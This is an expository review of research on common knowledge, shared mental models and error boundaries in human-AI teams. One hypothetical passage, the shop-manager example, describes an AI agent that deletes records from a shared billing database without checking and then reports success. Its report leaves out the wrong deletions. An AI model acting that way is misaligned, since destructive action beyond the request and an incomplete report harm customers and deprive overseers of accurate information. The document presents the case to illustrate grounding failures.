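Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge, though they allow that some participants may have used "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. The size of the losses also depended heavily on the penalties. If all arrival times are equally likely, going to the canteen whenever there is time beats always going to the office only if a mismatch costs less than about 6 cents. Acting on shared knowledge usually worked, since colleagues who both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 86% of the time.

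Common knowledge does not always produce the best coordination either. In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013) had pairs play thirteen rounds of a game in which the lower of two choices limits what both can earn. After a few practice rounds, players were advised to make the choice that would pay best if both made it. The advice helped even when neither player knew that the other had also received it. Under some conditions, pairs with two levels of shared knowledge coordinated more often than pairs who had heard the advice read aloud, which surprised the researchers. Repeated rounds also let partners learn from each other's choices, so they may depend less on what they knew at the start.

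More recent work suggests how people recognize common knowledge without working through the levels. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards and a coffee spill. The guards either saw the spill in full view of each other or watched from separate aisles, each unaware of the other. The researchers then asked whether one guard had reason to believe a statement with 18 levels of "she knows that I know". Such a statement is too deeply nested to follow, but 89.5% of participants agreed that the belief was justified when the guards had seen each other, compared with 17.5% when they hadn't.

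People therefore seem to infer all the levels at once from a public event, which is logically sound. The 17.5% mistakenly inferred mutual awareness from private knowledge. De Freitas and Pinker made a similar mistake while designing the study, and Huang caught it. The experiment measured what people infer about others, but not whether they would take a risk based on those inferences.

### Substitutes for certainty

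Teams can use the shortcut by making information public. Halpern and Moses note that when computers share one memory and base their knowledge on its contents, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. The nearest equivalent for a drone crew is a target list on one large screen, where members can see each other looking at it. Separate copies on private screens don't have the same effect, because the photographer can't tell whether the pilot has looked. Announcing a change on an open channel also does more to create common knowledge than telling each member the same words separately.

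A shared clock helps when messages take time to arrive. Suppose everyone knows that every message arrives within a minute. A message marked "sent at 10:00" is then common knowledge at 10:01. If the message carries no time and may take anywhere up to a minute, the sender and receiver need another minute for each further level of knowing what the other knows, so they never reach common knowledge.

Read-back means repeating a message to its sender. When the navigator sends a radius limit of 5 and the pilot repeats "radius 5", the navigator learns that the message arrived and that the pilot read it correctly. The email game suggests that the crew should agree to stop after the read-back. The pilot should then act on the limit without waiting for further confirmation, and the navigator should resend it if no read-back comes.

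A team that agrees on a default beforehand can act on it without a message. The impossibility result doesn't apply to what members would all know together without one, including anything they agreed earlier. If the generals had agreed the day before to attack at dawn unless recalled, they could have attacked without sending a messenger, but calling off the attack would have raised the same problem. The default should therefore be whatever does least harm when a message goes missing. In the drone crew, leaving out the speed means "no limit", so the pilot can't tell whether a target has no limit or the limit never arrived. If the crew agreed instead that silence means "wait", and that the navigator types "s none" for a target without a limit, a lost message would delay the photograph but not prevent it.

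## Teams with AI members: measuring what is shared

When a team includes an AI system, experimenters can fix exactly what one member knows about the other, which is impossible with two people, but few have done so. Most have changed who is on the team and then observed how much understanding developed, which can't show whether the understanding improved the work.

### Emergency crews with AI members

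NeoCITIES is a simulation in which three players run the emergency services of a fictional city. One controls the police, one the fire service and one the hazardous-materials team, and each sends units to events on a map. A tanker collision needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck, so all three players must respond. The chemical truck is slow, and events that wait too long expire and earn nothing. Players therefore do better if they can guess where the others will send their units next.

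McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, tested three-member teams of every possible make-up, from all human to all AI, with ten teams of each. The AI agents could send out units but could not chat. All-human teams scored lowest, mixed teams higher, and all-AI teams highest. Yet people in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did, and these ratings did not predict performance.

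The agents may simply have been good at the game. Replacing a person with a more skilled agent can raise the team's score even if the remaining people don't understand what it is doing, and the agent's skill can hide worse coordination. Comparing the scores of human and mixed teams is therefore weak evidence about the value of shared mental models.

Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022), in *Let's Think Together!*, used the same simulation to study three-member teams with no, one or two AI members. They examined the content and structure of people's mental models, and how much understanding people felt they shared. In both human and mixed teams, shared understanding developed gradually, and communication sped it up. But people in mixed teams trusted their AI teammates less and felt that they shared less understanding.

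*Let's Think Together!* also reports that the similarity of team mental models was inconsistent in mixed teams, which is different from being low. If a study compares only the human members, some of this inconsistency would be expected because there are fewer pairs to average. A team of three people has three pairs, so one unusual pair has less effect on the average. If one of the three members is an AI, only one pair of people is left. If two are AIs, there is no pair of people, so the researchers have to decide what the AI's mental model is before they can calculate similarity.

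Two kinds of communication were especially useful in mixed teams: messages about actions and explicit statements of goals. "Chemical truck going to the tanker" would be a message about an action, and "keep the SWAT van free for the senator" would state a goal. People can often leave such things unsaid because they can guess a teammate's goal by asking what they would want in that person's place. That guess is probably less reliable when the teammate is a program. However, the experiment varied who was on the team but did not vary how openly members stated their goals. Teams that already understood the task may have found their goals easier to state.

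Later studies have the same limitation. *I See You*, another NeoCITIES experiment, varied how much spatial information teams received. With more information, mental models tended to be more similar in mixed teams and less similar in human teams, but the follow-up tests were inconclusive. *Coordinating Minds* (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to chat-based problem-solving teams with or without an AI collaborator, and the human-only teams reported more mutual learning. *AI-teaming*, a review by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. These results are fairly consistent about how people feel in mixed teams, but less consistent about how much the team members share.

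### Varying what the partners exchange

A small student experiment at Delft University of Technology more directly tested the effect of stating intentions. In *Sharing human mental model with an AI agent to achieve team effectiveness*, Nawar, Verhagen and colleagues had 24 people each play a game with an AI agent. Each pair searched twelve rooms for four blocks and delivered them in a fixed order. Some pairs could exchange facts about the world, such as where a block was. Others could exchange intentions, such as which room they would search next. The rest could exchange both or neither.

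| What the pair exchanged | Average time to finish (game ticks) | Average messages from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,904 | – |
| World knowledge | 1,372 | 5.2 |
| Intentions | 1,185 | 7.0 |
| Both | 1,165 | 11.2 |

Every kind of exchange worked better than silence. Exchanging only intentions seemed to work about as well as exchanging everything, but with only six people in each group, the differences between the three kinds of exchange were not statistically significant. People who exchanged only world knowledge sometimes carried a block to the delivery point and found that the agent had already delivered one like it. They also trusted the agent less than any other group did, including the people who played in silence.

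Part of the benefit comes from the agent's program, which skips any room that the person says they have searched or will search, so each such message can save the agent a trip. The experiment therefore shows that these messages help a pair whose agent can use them, but the researchers didn't measure how much the messages changed the person's mental model.

### Fixing both sides' knowledge

Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams (2017), in *A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams*, proposed a way to extend shared mental models to teams with artificial members, but it was largely untested whether the benefits would extend too. Walsh (2023), working in Karen Feigh's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tested this in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* by setting what the person and the AI each knew.

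The 117 participants each placed a relief resource on a map twelve times. Coloured overlays showed the value of each square, and an AI drew a box around the area it considered best. Two colours could cause trouble:

- Purple squares had been evacuated, and choosing one cost 25 points. Walsh told most participants that these squares were densely populated and worth 50 points.
- Red squares had a high value but were too dangerous for people to enter, so participants could not select them. One version of the AI took this into account. The other did not, and in half of the tasks the square it considered best was red.

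Some of the participants with the wrong value for purple also learned that the AI made mistakes and valued purple differently, but not whose value was right. The others were falsely told that the AI had the same information as they did and was always accurate. This produced five groups. A quiz checked that participants had understood their instructions.

| Group | Person knows the value of purple | Person has an accurate picture of the AI | AI knows red is off limits |
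|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shared model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-way team model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person's model of the AI only | No | Yes | No |
| AI's model of the person only | No | No | Yes |
| No team model | No | No | No |

In *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023), people who were wrong only about purple scored about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than those with complete knowledge. People who were also wrong about the AI scored about 22 points lower. An AI that knew about red squares raised scores by about 5 points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 2 to a gain of 13. Its clearer benefit was saving people about 8 seconds and 5 clicks per task.

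In the one-way group where only the person had an accurate picture of the AI, people made up for the AI's lack of one, but they needed more time and effort. In the group where only the AI had an accurate picture of the person, people made little effort and scored significantly worse than people in the two-way group. This is plausibly because one mistake is much easier to notice than the other. People find out at once that they can't select a red square, but they have no reason to doubt what they believe about purple until they choose it and score zero.

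Because Walsh controlled what each side knew, this is better evidence of cause than the NeoCITIES studies. But it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because telling people that the AI valued purple differently also hinted that their own value might be wrong. Some of the 9-point difference between the groups with and without an accurate picture of the AI may come from learning about the task rather than from predicting a teammate.

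The design also left out the most informative group, pairs in which the person and the AI shared a mistake, because the AI always had the right value for purple.

### One person managing two agents

Two AI agents can share a mistake, and a later experiment from the same group included this case. In Narayanan and Feigh's *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), 80 people each managed a disaster-relief team with two AI agents. One agent suggested where to put food, and the other suggested where to put a generator. Both agents used maps of flooding and no-go areas, which they condensed into a single map for the manager.

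For half the managers, the two agents always produced the same condensed map, which was wrong in six of the twelve tasks. For the other half, the agents' maps conflicted in six tasks, with one agent right and the other wrong. Within each half, the researchers explained to some managers how the agents processed information and where they went wrong.

When the agents agreed, the explanation had no detectable effect on the score. When the agents conflicted, managers without the explanation made better decisions on average, which surprised the researchers. These managers also took longer and looked at more maps. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the unexplained conflict made them more vigilant, while the explanation initially gave the other managers an "illusion of understanding".

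They also argue that an accurate model of the agents helps managers improve over time. When the agents conflicted, managers with the explanation improved by about 1.0 point per task and managers without it by about 0.6. Only the first trend was statistically significant. But the difference between the trends is smaller than its standard error, so the experiment gives little reason to think that one group learned faster.

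The explanation did make decisions faster and, when the agents conflicted, less mentally demanding. Managers who had it also accepted more of the agents' suggestions, but they were no better at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. The explanation may be worth having for a manager who has to act quickly, but probably not for one whose main job is to catch errors.

The manager also had no warning when both agents made the same mistake, because their condensed maps agreed, and neither map was correct. If the maps differed, the manager could see that something was wrong, and one of them was still correct.

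### How an AI changes what people share

An AI can also affect the mental models that people share with each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomized experiments on this effect. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer customer complaints. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to favour either empathic or formal language. Each participant then spoke for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version the participant had used.

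Participants repeated an average of 3.00 words per utterance from their own chatbot session. They would have matched 2.79 words from the session of someone in the other group, because both had worked on the same complaints. The chatbot's style therefore accounts for about one extra word in every five utterances. The effect is small, but it carried over to a conversation with another person, without the chatbot.

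In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people worked on a puzzle by video call while an AI "Puzzle Master" played recorded messages. Its voice sounded either human or robotic, and its hints were either helpful or unhelpful. After it mentioned an object, teams talked about that object more and became more likely to use the AI's name for it. When the hints were unhelpful, teams resisted the AI's terms for the central parts of the puzzle but still adopted its terms for minor ones. The researchers compared terms the AI had just used with terms it hadn't, so the teams' general drift towards a common vocabulary can't explain these results.

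The evidence about shared mental models is weaker. Riedl and colleagues measured them with six questions about whether members agreed on strategy, so the result is about perceived agreement. They report a significant difference between the four conditions, but the published test statistic would normally imply a p-value of about .002, not the reported .041. The test also treats the 69 people as independent, although teammates had spent 40 minutes influencing each other. There were only five teams in each condition. Every team had an AI, so the experiment can compare kinds of AI but can't show the effect of adding one.

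If the pattern is real, both the AI's hints and its voice mattered. An unhelpful AI was associated with less alignment between people when its voice sounded human, but with more when its voice sounded robotic. Riedl and colleagues think people found the robotic voice easier to treat as an outsider and united against it. Most participants did not consider the AI a member of the team, so an AI may influence a team's shared understanding without having any part in it.

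### What counts as the AI's mental model

Comparing a person's mental model with an AI's requires a way to measure the AI's. In the map experiment, researchers could read the AI's model directly from its program. Its whole model of the user was a rule that gave red squares a value of −1. The rule adapted the AI's advice to what the user could do, so it counts as a model of the user in a limited sense, but it contained nothing about danger or why a person would avoid it.

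Reading an AI's internal state is much harder when designers have not written its rules. Narayanan and Feigh point out that people cannot trace a deep neural network's decision back through understandable steps. Even if researchers find a pattern inside a network that tracks the user's workload, they still have to show that the pattern affects what the AI does, because a pattern the AI never uses would not help it coordinate.

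Researchers could also question the AI by giving a language model the same concept pairs that people rate and comparing the two sets of answers with Pathfinder. If the model's answers changed when researchers reworded the questions, the resulting score would mean little. Even if the answers were stable, researchers would have to compare them with the model's actions.

Researchers can also work from the actions alone, as Walsh did with people in an earlier version of the map task. A statistical model estimated which overlays had influenced each person's choices. A second program used people's behaviour to sort them into two broad decision strategies, with an error rate of about 8% on a map of Chicago and 19% on one of Houston. In a later experiment, however, matching a decision aid to a person's strategy made no significant difference to performance. Kolb and Feigh (2024) take up a similar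 problem for robots in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*. They say robots typically treat their human teammates as black boxes.

Researchers' inferences from behaviour depend on which situations they observe. In the map experiment, the two versions of the AI differed only in whether they had the information that red squares were off limits. Both would recommend the best square when it was any other colour, so someone who watched only those tasks would conclude that both had the same model of the user. An observer could tell them apart only when the best square was red. Similarly, a teammate who has practised with an AI only on tasks where its missing information makes no difference can't tell from its behaviour that the information is missing.

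Conversely, researchers can measure how accurately a person understands an AI by planting errors in its advice. Walsh told 32 people which conditions an AI had to meet when placing a resource, then deliberately had it break some of them. People's ratings were 96% accurate when the AI met none of the conditions and 90% accurate when it met all of them, but only about 80% accurate in between. They tended to rate it too high when it met most conditions and too low when it met few. Yet they could usually identify which conditions it had broken, so their overall ratings were less precise than their knowledge of its mistakes.

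## AI advisers: learning when the AI is wrong

In the simplest human-AI team, an AI recommends an answer and a person accepts or overrides it. For example, a program predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, and a doctor decides whether to enrol the patient in an expensive follow-up programme. The doctor needs to know when the program is wrong, but not how it works. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. If the program fails only on older patients with high blood pressure, a doctor who has learned this can ignore its predictions for those patients and follow them for everyone else.

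### A game with a faulty assistant

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how well people learn an error boundary. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommends whether to label each one defective. The player can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer. The correct labels are random, so players can't learn to judge the objects themselves. They can only learn which objects Marvin gets wrong, which might be all the blue squares.

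Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who accepts everything earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as a player who always computes. A player whose mental model of Marvin includes the error boundary accepts the correct 80% and computes the rest, which earns an average of 3.2 cents per object.

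Average earnings moved closer to the best possible score as players gained experience. One player's Marvin failed on small circles. The player first learned to override it on small red circles, and was then surprised when it also failed on small blue ones. Most of this player's mistakes came before round 45. After one last mistake on a small red circle, the player seemed to work out that colour didn't matter.

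Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Teams earned more when the AI adviser, Marvin, failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when players could see more features, since any of them might explain a mistake. For a given number of visible features, however, teams earned more when a single combination included more of them. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific.

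Randomness also made learning harder. Players still improved with practice in versions where Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the description and was always right about the rest. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the other objects, only about half of the players made the better choice, and practice barely helped. This may be partly because accepting a recommendation on one of those other objects was now worth only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, instead of 4, so players had little to gain from working out that they should accept.

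A predictable AI can be a better partner than a more accurate one. If Marvin were right 90% of the time but failed without any pattern, the player's best strategy would be to accept every recommendation, earning 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 cents per object. A player who knows that the 80% accurate Marvin always fails on blue squares earns 3.2 cents. In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) shows formally that, in a simple setting, training an AI to account for the user's mental model can produce a better team than training the most accurate AI.

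The game probably overstates how well people learn. Each version had 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. That would also have excluded people who tried and failed. The game also had a button that always gave the right answer, which few real jobs have.

### What people expect of an AI

Marvin's players began without knowing its weaknesses, but people usually bring expectations to an AI. In an experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions on four topics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Without feedback, they guessed on average that the AI had scored 3.0 points higher than they had, and that the other person had scored 0.8 points higher. The researchers had chosen AIs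 that were about as accurate on each topic as the other people whose scores were estimated, so the actual scores did not justify the difference.

Participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less between topics than a person's. This expectation makes an error boundary harder to find, because someone who thinks an AI is equally good at everything has no reason to look for its weak topics. Feedback helped, and participants who saw the real scores made most of their adjustments within the first four to six sets.

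An AI can also show how confident it is, or explain its answers. Bansal tested both on reviews of beer and books, where people judged whether a review was positive, and on questions from a law school admission test. People and the AI were about equally accurate, and they did better together than either did alone. But explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence alone. When the AI was wrong about a beer review or a law question, an explanation of its preferred answer made people less accurate, plausibly because it made the wrong answer more convincing.

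### When the AI is updated

An update to an AI can make its user's knowledge of its errors out of date. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned which 20 it gets wrong and overrides all of them correctly. The team gets all 100 right. The developer then replaces the AI with one that is right on 90 cases. Eight of its ten errors are among the 80 cases where the user trusts it, and the other two are among the 20 that the user still overrides. The user accepts the eight errors, so the team's score falls to 92 even though the new AI is more accurate.

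Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old AI got right that the new one also gets right. If $h_1$ is the old AI and $h_2$ the new one, then in this example

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases both get right}}{\text{cases } h_1 \text{ gets right}}=\frac{72}{80}=0.9$$

If the new AI's errors were unrelated to the old one's, it would fail on about 10% of the 80 trusted cases, which is eight, so this update is not unusually bad. With Marvin's payoffs, the team's earnings would fall by half, from 80 × 4 = 320 cents to 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents. Once the user had learned the new boundary, earnings would rise to 90 × 4 = 360 cents. A fully compatible update, with all ten errors among the old 20, would not reduce earnings on the first day, and the user could take their time discovering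 the improvement.

Bansal and colleagues tested updates to the AI in the Marvin game. Players had 150 rounds, and an update at the 75th raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. After a compatible update, Marvin might fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. After an incompatible one, it also failed on some objects it used to get right. Compared with no update, compatible updates improved team performance and incompatible ones reduced it, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Performance stabilised as players learned which objects Marvin now got wrong, so the harm from an incompatible update depends partly on how soon the next update arrives.

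The payoffs made this result likely. The update could raise a perfect player's earnings only from 3.2 to 3.4 cents per object, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, while accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents. In a job where mistakes do little harm, or where the update improves the AI much more, the more accurate AI could be worth the disruption.

Developers can produce incompatible updates without meaning to. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples, and then on 5,000, to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a patient would die in hospital, or a borrower would default. The extra data improved every classifier, but compatibility with the old version ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Some caution is warranted about the lowest figure, because the researchers measured improvement by how well a classifier ranked cases, not by how many it got right.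 A new classifier with a compatibility of 0.40 can get as many cases right as the old one only if the old one got no more than 62.5% right.

Their remedy is to make new errors cost more during training. Standard training minimises a loss $L$, which is larger the further the classifier's prediction is from the right answer. The modified version minimises

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

where $D$ equals $L$ on cases the old classifier got right and zero on the others, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of the penalty. If $\lambda_c$ is 2, a mistake on a case the old classifier got right counts three times as much as the same mistake elsewhere. Some extra compatibility cost little in performance, but pushing it close to the maximum could cost a lot. Penalties that trained the new classifier to imitate the old one's predictions worked less well, since the old classifier was less accurate and its confidence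 less reliable.

The penalty protects every case the old AI got right, including cases where a particular user never trusted it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore tailors the penalty to each user to improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. One test treated groups in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, as the "users". The best version improved the trade-off by about 4% for some groups and 60% for another.

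### When the inputs change

The AI can also stay the same while its work changes. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the right answer to each input unchanged. Suppose Marvin is wrong on every blue square and right on everything else, and blue squares make up 20% of objects during practice and 60% afterwards. Its accuracy drops from 80% to 40%. A player who accepts everything, having learned only that Marvin is usually right, now loses 0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 4 = 8 cents per object, while one who accepts its advice on everything except blue squares still earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 cents. But knowing about blue squares doesn't help the player judge Marvin's advice on kinds of objects that never came up in practice, such as green triangles.

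There is little evidence on how people handle such shifts, and it is mostly discouraging. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports large randomised experiments on three tasks, using cases that resembled the AI's training data and cases that didn't. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, the teams did no better than the AI alone on the unfamiliar cases, even though people might be expected to add more where the AI does worse. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful, but they improved performance little and may have reinforced people's biases.

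*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes another experiment, by Chiang and Yin, in which people relied on the AI more on unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate. One possible reason is that people also find unfamiliar cases harder. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) review evidence that people's reliance on an AI depends on their own confidence and on the AI's stated confidence and overall performance. If an unfamiliar case makes someone less sure of their own answer, while the AI's record still looks good, following the AI will seem sensible.

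Steyvers and Kumar also cite studies in which people learned how far to rely on an AI without seeing the correct answers. They could do this by checking the AI on questions where they were confident. A user who suspects conditions have changed could do the same deliberately, by checking the AI on several recent cases they can judge themselves. This check would miss any new weakness that appears only on hard cases.

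### Lessons about weak spots

People who learn an AI's error boundary by trial and error have to make mistakes first, so it would be better to teach them where the AI tends to fail before they start. Stringham and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. Learning the models' failure patterns helped people anticipate when a model was likely to be wrong, but it did not improve the accuracy of the human-AI team.

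These results are compatible, because a user can recognise a likely error without knowing the right answer. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a lesson teaches the user to be suspicious of its answers to 25 of the questions. The AI is wrong on 12 of those 25, so the user now suspects more than half of its 20 errors. If the user answers all 25 alone and gets 60% right, they get 15 correct, compared with the AI's 13. The team's score rises from 80 to 82, a difference that a small study would probably miss. In the Marvin game, the user could have fixed all 12 errors with the compute button.

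A lesson is also limited by the list of failures it teaches, and Stringham and colleagues say that success depends on better automated ways of finding those failures. In a related approach, researchers have trained drone crews to calibrate their trust in an artificial pilot. But *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted that little research had yet compared how different patterns of AI errors affect teams. The Marvin experiments show that the pattern matters when a simple rule describes it, but much less is known about error patterns as varied as a language model's.

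### Why a team needs different errors

Research on shared mental models generally treats similarity between team members as an advantage. For an adviser, some kinds of similarity are useless, since an AI that makes all the same mistakes as its user can never correct one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, analyse this for yes-or-no questions. If the person is wrong with probability $e_H$ and the AI with probability $e_M$, then

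$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_He_M+\rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is also wrong. For two equally accurate members, it is 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions.

Suppose the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time. The last two columns of the table below show the team's accuracy if it sides with the correct member in three out of four disagreements, and if it always does.

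| Error correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | Right in 3 of 4 disagreements | Right in every disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 3.2% | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

If the team has to guess whom to believe, it scores 80% in every row, so different errors help only if the team can tell who is right. The person's knowledge of the AI's error boundary can make this possible. This largely resolves the tension between having different errors and having similar mental models, because the person should know accurately where the AI fails but should fail in different places.

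Guo and colleagues derive a threshold for the correlation. Above it, they argue, no rule for combining the two answers and confidence levels can beat the better member. The paper's threshold of 0.8 for two members who are each 80% accurate isn't a reliable guide for developers, because it comes from an approximation that holds only when accuracy is close to 50%. The paper's fuller formula gives 3.2, which would rule out nothing, since a correlation can't exceed 1. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), by contrast, concludes that a team that combines its evidence perfectly always beats both members, unless the AI's evidence already contains everything the person knows.

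Guo and colleagues' data support the general point that combining human and AI answers helps less as their errors become more alike. They combined the answers of people and AI models in 4,000 pairs that classified images. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while the other 1,847 gained 0.3, which was not statistically significant. However, they used a formula to combine the answers, and people do this less reliably. In a review of 106 experiments, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

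One reason may be that people count the same evidence twice. If a doctor and an AI both read a scan, the same shadow can mislead both, and the doctor may treat the AI's agreement as an independent second opinion. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* models this kind of mistake. It finds that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate, and that under some conditions the person would do better without the AI.

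Working together can make people's errors more alike. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed a large forecasting project in which some people worked in teams and saw each other's forecasts. Pairs from the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. The project also assigned training at random, and pairs with the same training shared no more errors than pairs with different training. Teams may not have been assigned at random, so teammates could have been alike from the start. Still, the comparison suggests that people can learn the same methods without making the same mistakes, and that the greater risk comes from seeing each other's answers.

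An AI adviser creates that risk whenever it shows its answer before the person has formed their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw two AI suggestions anchored on the first and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on tedious tasks, where people used them as a shortcut. Yet the study also found that people and AI had different strengths. When looking for sabotage, people noticed warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Asking people for their own answer first might preserve more of that difference, but it would take more time.

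People may also see little use in AI predictions that are very unlike their own, as Steyvers and Kumar note. The AI helps most when its user is confidently wrong, but its advice will then look like a mistake unless the user already knows that the AI is better at such cases.

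## Language-model partners: unstated assumptions and common ground

Unlike an adviser that only recommends an answer, a language model can discuss the task first. People who talk to each other build common ground, which is what they take each other to accept. According to Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991), what a speaker puts forward joins the common ground only once there is evidence that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. The evidence can be an "uh-huh", a sensible reply or the right action. If a drone pilot slows down after hearing the speed limit, the navigator doesn't need to hear "understood". Because people settle for enough understanding, they don't have to work through the endless levels of common knowledge.

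Clark and Brennan also argued that people try to keep their combined effort low (explained in Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*). A speaker will often give a rough description and let the listener ask about it, because composing a perfect one would take more work. The medium affects how much effort each step takes. Face to face, a nod takes almost none, and both people can point at the same object. In a text chat, someone has to type every confirmation, and a mistake can go unnoticed for several messages, but both sides can reread what they wrote.

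### One request, step by step

Suppose a shop manager tells an AI agent to remove the duplicates from the customer list before Friday's newsletter. The agent has access to the shop's database. This clear-sounding request leaves at least four things unstated, and the manager and the agent make different assumptions about them.

| Gap | The manager assumes | The agent assumes |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a duplicate | Same email address | Same name and postcode |
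| Which copy to keep | The newest | The oldest |
| Where to remove the others | The newsletter list | The customer database, which billing also uses |
| Whether to check first | The agent will show its changes before making them | The request is permission to delete |

The agent deletes a son's record because he shares a name and postcode with his father. Another customer has two records, and the agent keeps the older one even though the newer one shows that she has unsubscribed. No error message appears. The agent reports that it has removed 212 duplicates, and the manager writes "thanks". In an ordinary conversation, that reply would count as acceptance, but the manager and the agent disagree on all four points.

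If the agent had asked whether to match records by email or by name and address, the manager would have discovered the first disagreement but not the others. A restatement such as "You want each customer to appear only once" might have revealed nothing, because the manager would have agreed with it. A written plan would have worked better if the agent had specified that it would match names and postcodes, keep the oldest record and delete the rest from the customer database. The manager would still have had to read the plan and remember that billing uses the same database.

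Sometimes the request is clear but the person has a mistaken belief about the agent. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) give an example in their workshop proposal, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. Programmers use a .gitignore file to list files that their version-control software should ignore. A user who thinks a coding agent can't read those files may unintentionally send sensitive data to another company.

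### A puzzle that requires common ground

In their February 2026 benchmark, Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people and a language model build common ground as two people would. They paired each of 40 people with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a text chat. One partner, the helper, saw a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the worker, had 24 pieces, many similar, and had to recreate the pattern from the helper's descriptions. The person was the helper in half the pairs and the worker in the rest. In half the pairs, the helper also received snapshots of the worker's progress.

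After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in different arrangements. In earlier experiments, pairs of people who kept describing the same objects developed short names for them and needed fewer words and corrections.

The pairs with GPT-4.1 completed more puzzles correctly when the helper could see snapshots of the worker's progress, but they did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition. Pairs without the snapshots asked fewer clarifying questions and made fewer corrections than pairs with them, even though they should have needed to check more by asking.

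Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people asked less over time because the model did not build on their questions. In the chat logs, for example, one person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress, then described the next piece. Another person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to give the same correction in the next puzzle.

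The partners' vocabulary didn't converge much either, and people did most of the adapting. People shortened their descriptions to "the checkerboard", while the model kept writing out "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". People also adopted the model's identification numbers for pieces, though they then had to remember the numbers or look them up.

The experiment had only ten people in each combination of role and view. It included no human-human pairs, so the comparison with human conversation relies on older studies. Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models. The benefit of seeing the work will probably hold for newer models, though, because a helper who can see a misplaced piece doesn't depend on the worker to mention it.

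### What teammates leave out, and what they believe

Pairs of people leave a lot unsaid too. The May 2026 framework in *Are you with me?* divides the mismatches between teammates' beliefs into four types. The shop example contains two of them:

- In an omission, one teammate lacks a belief that the other holds. The manager knows that billing uses the database and the agent doesn't.
- In a belief contradiction, one believes something and the other believes the opposite.
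- A false belief conflicts with the established facts.
- An unsupported belief has nothing to confirm or contradict it.

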